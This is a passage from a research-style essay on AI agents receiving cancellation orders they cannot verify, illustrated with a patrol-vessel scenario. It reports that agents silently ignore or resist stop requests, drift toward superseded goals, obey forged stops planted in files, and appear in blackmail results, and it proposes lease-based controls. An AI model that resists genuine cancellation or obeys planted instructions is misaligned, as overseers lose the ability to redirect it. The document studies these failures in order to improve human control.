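| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Fable 5 behaves like the uncertain agent. It always stopped when it could check the request to stop, ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it couldn't check, and almost never obeyed a false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request, but an adversary could stop it by planting a sentence in a file. On the patrol vessel, an agent that behaved like Fable might ignore the genuine FRAGORD 2 at 1005, while one that behaved like Gemini might obey a forgery.

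The signature does not explain the whole drop between the two columns. The main experiment also named a trusted operator, gave the agent a fixed set of replies and reminded it that it could check. Any of these could have made the agent's priorities clearer.

In the runs without a check, 77% of the failures on the two sets of benchmark tasks were silent, meaning the agent kept working and recorded no refusal. If an agent did this on the vessel, the headquarters would find no evidence in the log that the agent had ever considered FRAGORD 2.

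The requests used six wordings. The closest to FRAGORD 2 was "The current task has been cancelled by the requesting team", followed by a note that the agent's changes would go unused. When a check was available, this wording produced the fewest failures in all three sets of tasks. When there was no check, the most failures came from a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget, with an order to stop at once. Some agents took the warning as a reason to hurry, and Kimi K3 wrote that it had to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. A plain cancellation explaining that the work is no longer needed seems safer than one that mentions a limit.

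The reasons that agents gave for not stopping help to separate honest doubt from attachment to the task. On Terminal-Bench 2, agents claimed that the request looked suspicious in 38.6% of the failures where a check was available. Most of these claims came from Qwen, and few of the responses used the check. Confusion about an unexpected message seems to explain Qwen's failures better than attachment does, even though an agent in honest doubt has every reason to use a check that has no downside. Attachment should grow as a task nears completion, but Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% near the start of the recorded work to 2.9% near the end.

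DeepSeek V4 Pro looks more attached. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, its failure rate rose from 1.6% early in the work to 6.1% late in the work. Across all the models on this benchmark, claims that the task was nearly finished also became more common towards the end.

Some agents kept going even after the check had confirmed the request to stop. Multiplying the failure rates by the share of failures that followed a successful check gives an estimate of about 0.2% of all responses on SWE-bench Verified, 0.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, and 0.9% on a set of recorded developer conversations. The last figure includes some agents that agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the reply for postponing. These rates are low, but doubt about the sender can't explain any of these failures.

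Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in an agent's instructions, and only in software work. They also inserted each request into a record and looked at the next response, so an agent that had steered a vessel for ten hours might behave differently.

### Goals that outlast their instructions

An agent can end up serving an earlier order without resisting the current one. In experiments on goal drift, researchers give an agent a goal and measure how far its behaviour departs from that goal over a long task.

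Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it had to pursue profit first and switch back once the fund was large enough. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing profit afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64.

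The agents drifted more through inaction than through action. Agents that had stopped buying the wrong shares often failed to sell the ones they already held. The patrol vessel could fail in the same way after FRAGORD 2. Its agent might stop steering towards the named ship but stay a mile away from it, because leaving requires a new manoeuvre.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the record of the profit phase. Replacing it with filler text of the same length mostly produced little drift. Replacing only the agent's own replies with nonsense produced more, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also advise against using their test to compare later models because it is too easy.

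Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, confirmed that the test had become too easy. Every newer model they tested held to its goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations, despite messages urging it to change goals. But several began to drift when they continued from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. If a vessel changed models mid-patrol, the new model could inherit the old one's mistakes.

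In one test that closely resembles a superseded order, the researchers had an agent pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions its goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched.

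The models had nothing to authenticate in this test, and only one goal was in force. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether the models that failed overlooked the change or gave more weight to the record of their earlier actions. The reasoning version's success gives some support to the first explanation, since a model that spends longer on its instructions is more likely to notice a change in them.

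Ambiguous instructions also caused some of the drift. In another test, agents put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones. GPT-5-mini stopped making this mistake once its instructions stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal. An agent that shadows the ship from 5 miles away makes a similar mistake, because it applies the new part of the order but keeps doing the old task.

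Arike and colleagues sharply reduced drift by telling agents that they had "one and only" one goal. A vessel with that instruction would be harder for an adversary to talk out of its mission, but it might also be harder for its own headquarters to redirect. If the agent can't verify either message, it may not be able to tell a real change of plan from an adversary's attempt at persuasion.

Whether an agent follows a doubtful order may also depend on what the order tells it to do. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of values. The agents readily broke instructions that went against security or privacy, but seldom abandoned those two values under pressure. A model with a similar leaning towards caution may accept an unverified order to keep away from a ship more easily than one to approach it. A military model could have the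 opposite leaning.

### What each explanation predicts

There are three recurring explanations for what the models did in these experiments: ambiguous instructions, attachment to a goal, and role-play, in which the model acts out the part the scene suggests. Each implies different behavior from an agent that receives an order it can't verify.

| Explanation | Unverifiable cancellation | Unverifiable replacement order | What should change the behaviour |
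|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Hesitates or continues, depending on the wording | Mixes the old and new tasks | A clear ranking and a description of how to comply |
| Attachment | Continues, more often as the task nears its end | Keeps the old task and adopts only what fits it | Little, even after the order is verified |
| Role-play | Obeys a routine message but suspects a dramatic one | Acts as the character in the scene would | A plainer setting, or training in a different role |

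Ambiguity is the best-supported explanation. When only the wording changed, Gemini's compliance rose from 7% to 100% and Grok 4's resistance fell from 72% to 2%. A few sentences would be unlikely to change a firm preference that much. Ambiguity also explains why agents comply when the request to stop comes after the task, since they then have no competing instructions to rank.

It doesn't explain the agents that verified a request and still carried on. Attachment explains those better, though the word may suggest too much. An agent that repeats its past actions would also keep shadowing after a valid cancellation, even without a real preference for doing so. The difference matters because a clean record with a short statement of current orders might fix a habit but wouldn't change a preference.

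Role-play best explains the blackmail results, given the effect of changing the AI's name. It seems less relevant to routine cancellations, which produced the fewest failures when agents could check them. But the patrol vessel's situation at 1005 isn't routine, because it is being jammed near a foreign ship and has an order that fails its signature check and may be an enemy trick. A model that has learned how stories like this go could start acting one out.

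For the relayed FRAGORD 2, the three explanations together predict that most current models would respond to clear wording, and that the remaining errors would depend largely on the choice of model. The figures for unchecked requests probably understate the difficulty, because those agents had one task and one request to stop, and the request obviously came later. The vessel's agent may not know which message came later, since an old cancellation could have been issued before the order it appears to cancel.

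A replacement order is also harder than a cancellation, which only requires an agent to stop. FRAGORD 2 both ends a task and sets a distance, so an agent could accept the distance and truthfully report that it was 10 miles from the ship while still following it.

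## Limits on authority that hold without contact

A model may ignore a cancellation that it can't verify, and during jamming the cancellation may never arrive. A headquarters therefore needs limits that take effect without a message. Several such limits come from computer networks, where machines often lose contact while they still have permission to act.

### Permission that lapses

A lease is permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989) devised leases, in *Leases*, for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation might hold a ten-second lease on a file. Until the lease expires, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server, and nobody can change the original without the workstation's approval. If the workstation loses contact, the server waits for the lease to expire before making a change.

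Headquarters could lease each of the patrol vessel's tasks separately. Suppose it sends a renewal every five minutes, and each renewal permits shadowing for 27 minutes and patrolling for 3 hours 13 minutes, the shelf lives worked out earlier. Firing a weapon could have a lease of zero minutes, so it would always need a live link. If the last renewal before the jamming goes out at 0925, permission to shadow ends at 0952 and permission to patrol at 1238. The link returns at 1130, so the patrol continues throughout.

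The agent also has to allow for clock error. If its clock and the headquarters' clock can differ by two minutes, it should stop shadowing when its own clock reads 0950. If its clock is two minutes slow, it then stops at 0952, just as the permission ends. If its clock is two minutes fast, it stops at 0948 and loses four minutes of shadowing. Gray and Cheriton likewise find that a slow clock is dangerous for whoever holds the lease, while a fast one only creates extra traffic. *Bodega* (2025), a recent design for reading shared data at distant sites, applies the allowance at both ends, so the headquarters would also wait until 0954 before assuming that the vessel had stopped.

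An adversary could keep the agent acting after its authority expires by using false satellite-navigation signals to set the vessel's clock back an hour. An onboard timer that no outside signal can adjust prevents this. Each renewal must also carry its time of issue, because an agent that counted 27 minutes from receipt would accept a renewal that had been delayed 40 minutes in a relay.

Leases protect orders less well than they protect files. The server can't change a leased file without the holder's approval, so the holder's copy stays correct. A commander can't promise to keep a plan unchanged for 27 minutes, so the lease only limits how long the vessel can act on a cancelled order. Because of the lease, headquarters also knows by when the shadowing must have ended, even without a message from the vessel.

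The commander can also cancel a task by not renewing permission for it, which works even if no message reaches the agent. If the USS Liberty had needed fresh permission every few hours to stay near the coast, it would have had to leave when the renewals stopped, even though the Pentagon had mistakenly sent its new orders to the Philippines. This works only if someone stops the renewals. Software that renews permission automatically should stop when the commander begins to reconsider, not when the staff finish drafting the new order.

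Asking an officer to approve every renewal by hand would create a different problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests for approval cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad standing permissions. It also notes that a permission can outlast its purpose. For example, if the named ship entered port at 0935, the vessel would have nothing to shadow, but its permission would remain valid for another 17 minutes.

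Something other than the agent should also enforce the time limit. Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of the Redlock locking algorithm, explains that checking a lease just before acting is not enough, because a program can pause between the check and the action. A language model might check its permission at 0949, spend four minutes planning, and steer back towards the ship at 0953, after the permission has expired. A simple controller between the agent and the rudder could refuse that command. The controller would also need a stored course for turning away, because a vessel that stops accepting commands will stay on its last heading.

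Any task that the agent passes on needs the same limit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for networks of agents, requires that delegated permission be no broader and last no longer than the original. If the vessel launches a small drone to photograph the ship, the drone's permission must also end by 0952. Otherwise the drone could continue after the vessel stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which sub-agents keep running after someone terminates their supervisor.

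### How long should permission last?

Shortening the expiry period reduces the time an agent spends acting on cancelled orders, but it also makes the agent drop more orders that are still valid. The table shows the average results of a two-hour break in contact, assuming that headquarters changes its orders every two hours on average and that any change cancels the shadowing. Each expiry period starts when the link fails. In the last column, as in the earlier calculations, a minute spent on a cancelled order counts as four times as bad as a minute of lost shadowing.

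| Expiry period | Minutes on a cancelled order | Minutes of valid shadowing lost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.4 | 66 | 68 |
| 27 minutes | 3 | 52 | 63 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 29 | 80 |
| 2 hours | 44 | 0 | 177 |

With these values, setting the period too short adds little to the total. Cutting it from 27 minutes to ten raises the total by about 8%, while extending it to two hours nearly triples it. The balance would be different for a vessel protecting a ferry, because people could die if it abandoned the task.

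An adversary can end the mission by jamming the link, and no lease prevents this. *T-Lease* (2021), which presents a lease protocol meant to withstand attack, checks that nobody can keep using an expired lease even when an attacker is present. It assumes there is no attacker when it checks that holders can obtain leases. On the vessel, a jammer could likewise cut the shadowing short but could not prolong it.

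Setting a different period for each task limits what the adversary gains. It would have to block five renewals in a row to stop the shadowing, but jam for more than three hours to stop the patrol. A second route, such as a relay through a friendly ship, would make both harder to stop. Stronger codes would not help much against jamming. *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026) finds that Europe's train-control system would remain open to remote denial-of-service attacks even with the countermeasures researchers have proposed, and recommends redundant communications.

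That rail system also shows how designers can avoid the problem by never letting permission lapse. A train can brake automatically if it hears nothing for a set time, but *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols* (Chothia, De Ruiter and Thomas, 2016) reports that by default the train waits indefinitely and does not react. A short limit could stop trains in places without radio coverage, although the standard allows them to be warned of these places in advance. Before a planned radio silence, a headquarters could similarly grant a longer permission for that period only.

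### Orders that stand alone

The headquarters could have avoided the confusion at 1130 by writing FRAGORD 3 like this:

> This order replaces FRAGORDs 1 and 2. Do not shadow the named ship. Stay at least 5 nautical miles from it. Remain in area B and report contacts until 1800.

The agent would then have the right instructions at 1130, 40 minutes earlier than under the best sorting rule. When FRAGORD 2 arrived at 1210, the agent could file it without acting on it.

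A full order is easier to lose than an amendment because it is longer. Suppose an amendment fits in one radio packet and a full order takes five, and each packet has an independent 90% chance of arriving. An amendment then gets through 90% of the time and a full order only 59%. But an agent that relies on amendments needs all of them, and the chance that it has every one is 73% after three amendments and 35% after ten. On these figures, repeating the full order becomes more reliable after the fifth amendment. The next full order to arrive also makes up for any that were lost, whereas a lost amendment stays missing until someone resends it.

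A headquarters could combine the two methods by sending short amendments that always repeat the task and the minimum distance, and a full order every few hours. Staff would have to mark clearly which kind they were sending, because a full order, unlike an amendment, cancels whatever it leaves out. A clerk who forgot to include the line about reporting contacts in a full order would end the reporting by accident.

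### Accepting restrictions on weaker proof

Most of the harm in the invented example comes from continuing to shadow the ship, which suggests that the agent should accept an order to stop on weaker proof than an order to go closer. Under the values used for shadowing, wrongly ignoring a genuine order to stop carries a loss of 4, and wrongly obeying a forged one carries a loss of 1. The agent should therefore obey an unverified order to stop if the chance that it is genuine is above 20%. For an unverified order to begin shadowing, the losses are reversed, so the chance must be above 80%.

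European railways have tried an extreme version of this rule. Ordinary messages to a train carry a code that proves their origin, but emergency stops do not. Using an automated theorem prover, Chothia and colleagues found that an intruder on the radio channel could insert emergency stops but could not forge, replay or reorder ordinary messages. They expect such stops to cause disruption more than collisions. The worst case is a train that stops where it has no radio coverage, because controllers then can't cancel the stop. They recommend that emergency stops also carry the code and keep their priority.

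Saboteurs did much the same to an older radio system in Poland in August 2023. They broadcast a stop signal near Szczecin that halted at least 20 trains and disrupted traffic for hours, according to Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways*. The signal was three tones with nothing to prove who sent them. An expert quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* said the necessary equipment cost about $30.

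An adversary that can send forgeries this easily will send enough of them that fewer than 20% of the orders are genuine. The patrol vessel could limit the damage by obeying an unverified stop order for only 30 minutes while it seeks confirmation, then resuming if none arrives and its permission is still valid. A forged order to stop shadowing that arrived at 1005, during the jamming, would gain the adversary very little because the permission to shadow would already have lapsed. A forged order to abandon the patrol would do much more damage, so the headquarters should require full proof for any order of that kind.

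It isn't always clear what counts as a restriction. FRAGORD 3 sets a distance of 5 miles, which is stricter than FRAGORD 1 but looser than FRAGORD 2. At 1130 the agent can't tell which comparison is relevant. Some orders to stop are also dangerous. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, a US government security advisory, warns that forged brake commands could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The commander should therefore list in advance which orders the agent may accept on weak proof, rather than let a language model decide which orders sound cautious.

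### Reversible acts while an order is missing

Between 1130 and 1210, when the agent knows it is missing an order, it could limit itself to acts that headquarters can undo, such as moving away, watching from a distance, recording and reporting. It would not fire, board another vessel, or delete its records.

The list should depend on how an act affects other people, as well as on whether the vessel can return to its earlier position. A vessel that approaches the named ship can turn back, but by then the ship's crew may have called for help or opened fire. Moving away may also be irreversible if the ship then disappears. The commander has to decide which loss is worse, and in this example moving away is the better choice under the earlier values.

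This rule takes effect only when the agent discovers the gap at 1130, but the lapse of permission covers the time before that. Renewals can reveal a gap sooner if each one carries the number of the latest order. If the link were working and a clerk had misrouted FRAGORD 2, the next renewal would expose the error within five minutes. Trains in the European system have no such check. Their messages carry timestamps that must increase, but Chothia and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether a message has gone missing. They suggest adding a counter.

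A full replacement order would lift the restriction even if an adversary kept blocking FRAGORD 2.

### Reconnecting

When the link returns at 1130, the agent shouldn't simply start processing whatever messages arrive. It could first go through four steps:

1. Report which orders it has, which numbers are missing, and what it has done since 0930.
2. Receive a full statement of its current orders from the headquarters.
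3. Cancel any plans or delegated tasks that depend on older orders.
4. Confirm the new orders, and only then resume tasks whose permission has lapsed.

The third step is difficult because some of the agent's commands may already have left the vessel. For example, if the agent asked a camera drone on another ship at 0929 to photograph the named ship, and a relay held the request until 1140, the agent would have no way to recall it.

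Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a program receives permission. In his example, one program gets permission with token 33 and then freezes. Its lease expires, and a second program gets token 34 and writes to a shared file. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the storage system rejects the write because it has already handled a higher number.

The headquarters could number its standing instructions in the same way, using 4 for the shadowing instruction and 5 for the instruction that applies from 1000 onwards. The agent's request to the drone would then carry the number 4. If the drone's controller had already received a command numbered 5, it would refuse the request, even though the request was genuine and the agent had permission when sending it.

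Fencing protects only systems that have received the newer number. If the other ship was also out of contact, its controller would still have 4 as the latest number and would launch the drone. The headquarters must also sign the numbers, or an adversary could send a command numbered 900 and block every genuine order after it. Only one authority can issue the numbers. Kleppmann notes that a counter kept on one computer is lost if that computer fails, while separate counters on several computers get out of sync. Two headquarters would have the same problem and would need an agreed way to choose the next number.

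### Testing with disrupted orders

To test whether these measures work together, researchers could put a program between a simulated headquarters and a simulated vessel. In different runs, the program would delay, drop, repeat or reorder the orders, or add a contradictory one from another source. The simulator would record, minute by minute, what the commander wanted, so researchers could compare it with what the vessel did. Some breaks in contact should coincide with changes of plan, since jamming often coincides with them.

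The most important measures are how long the agent acts on cancelled orders, how many valid orders it wrongly refuses, and how many harmful acts it commits. Researchers need all three, because an agent that never left port would do no harm and never act on a cancelled order, but it would also fail to carry out valid orders to sail. They should also separate the time before news of a cancellation reached the vessel from the time after, since only the time after can show that the agent mishandled the news.

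The invented example shows why the test needs runs in which nothing changes. The table follows four designs until the patrol ends at 1800.

| Design | Minutes shadowing after the cancellation | Valid shadowing lost | Valid shadowing lost if the commander cancels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest arrival | 470 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort orders by number | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort, with full replacement orders | 90 | 0 | 0 |
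| Sort, with permission that lapses | 0 | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |

If the commander cancels nothing, letting permission lapse loses the ship for the last 100 minutes of the jamming. The same design seems to have almost no downside when judged only on the original story.

Harmful acts should be rare, so estimating their rate takes many runs. If an agent commits none in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs with no harmful acts.

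Laboratories have built some of the necessary tools. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tests cooperating machines under six kinds of communication problems, including delay, loss, mismatched clocks and outdated memory. In its most severe loss setting, about one message in five arrives. The messages carry the machines' observations of their surroundings and each other, so the benchmark tests how machines handle outdated information but not cancelled orders.

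*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) applies fault testing to teams of language-model agents. It notes that ordinary networks have long had ways to handle lost, late, repeated and reordered messages, but that a message can arrive intact and still be out of date. The receiving agent therefore has to check whether its content is still valid. To adapt either test to military orders, researchers would have to add a commander who changes the plan while the link is down.
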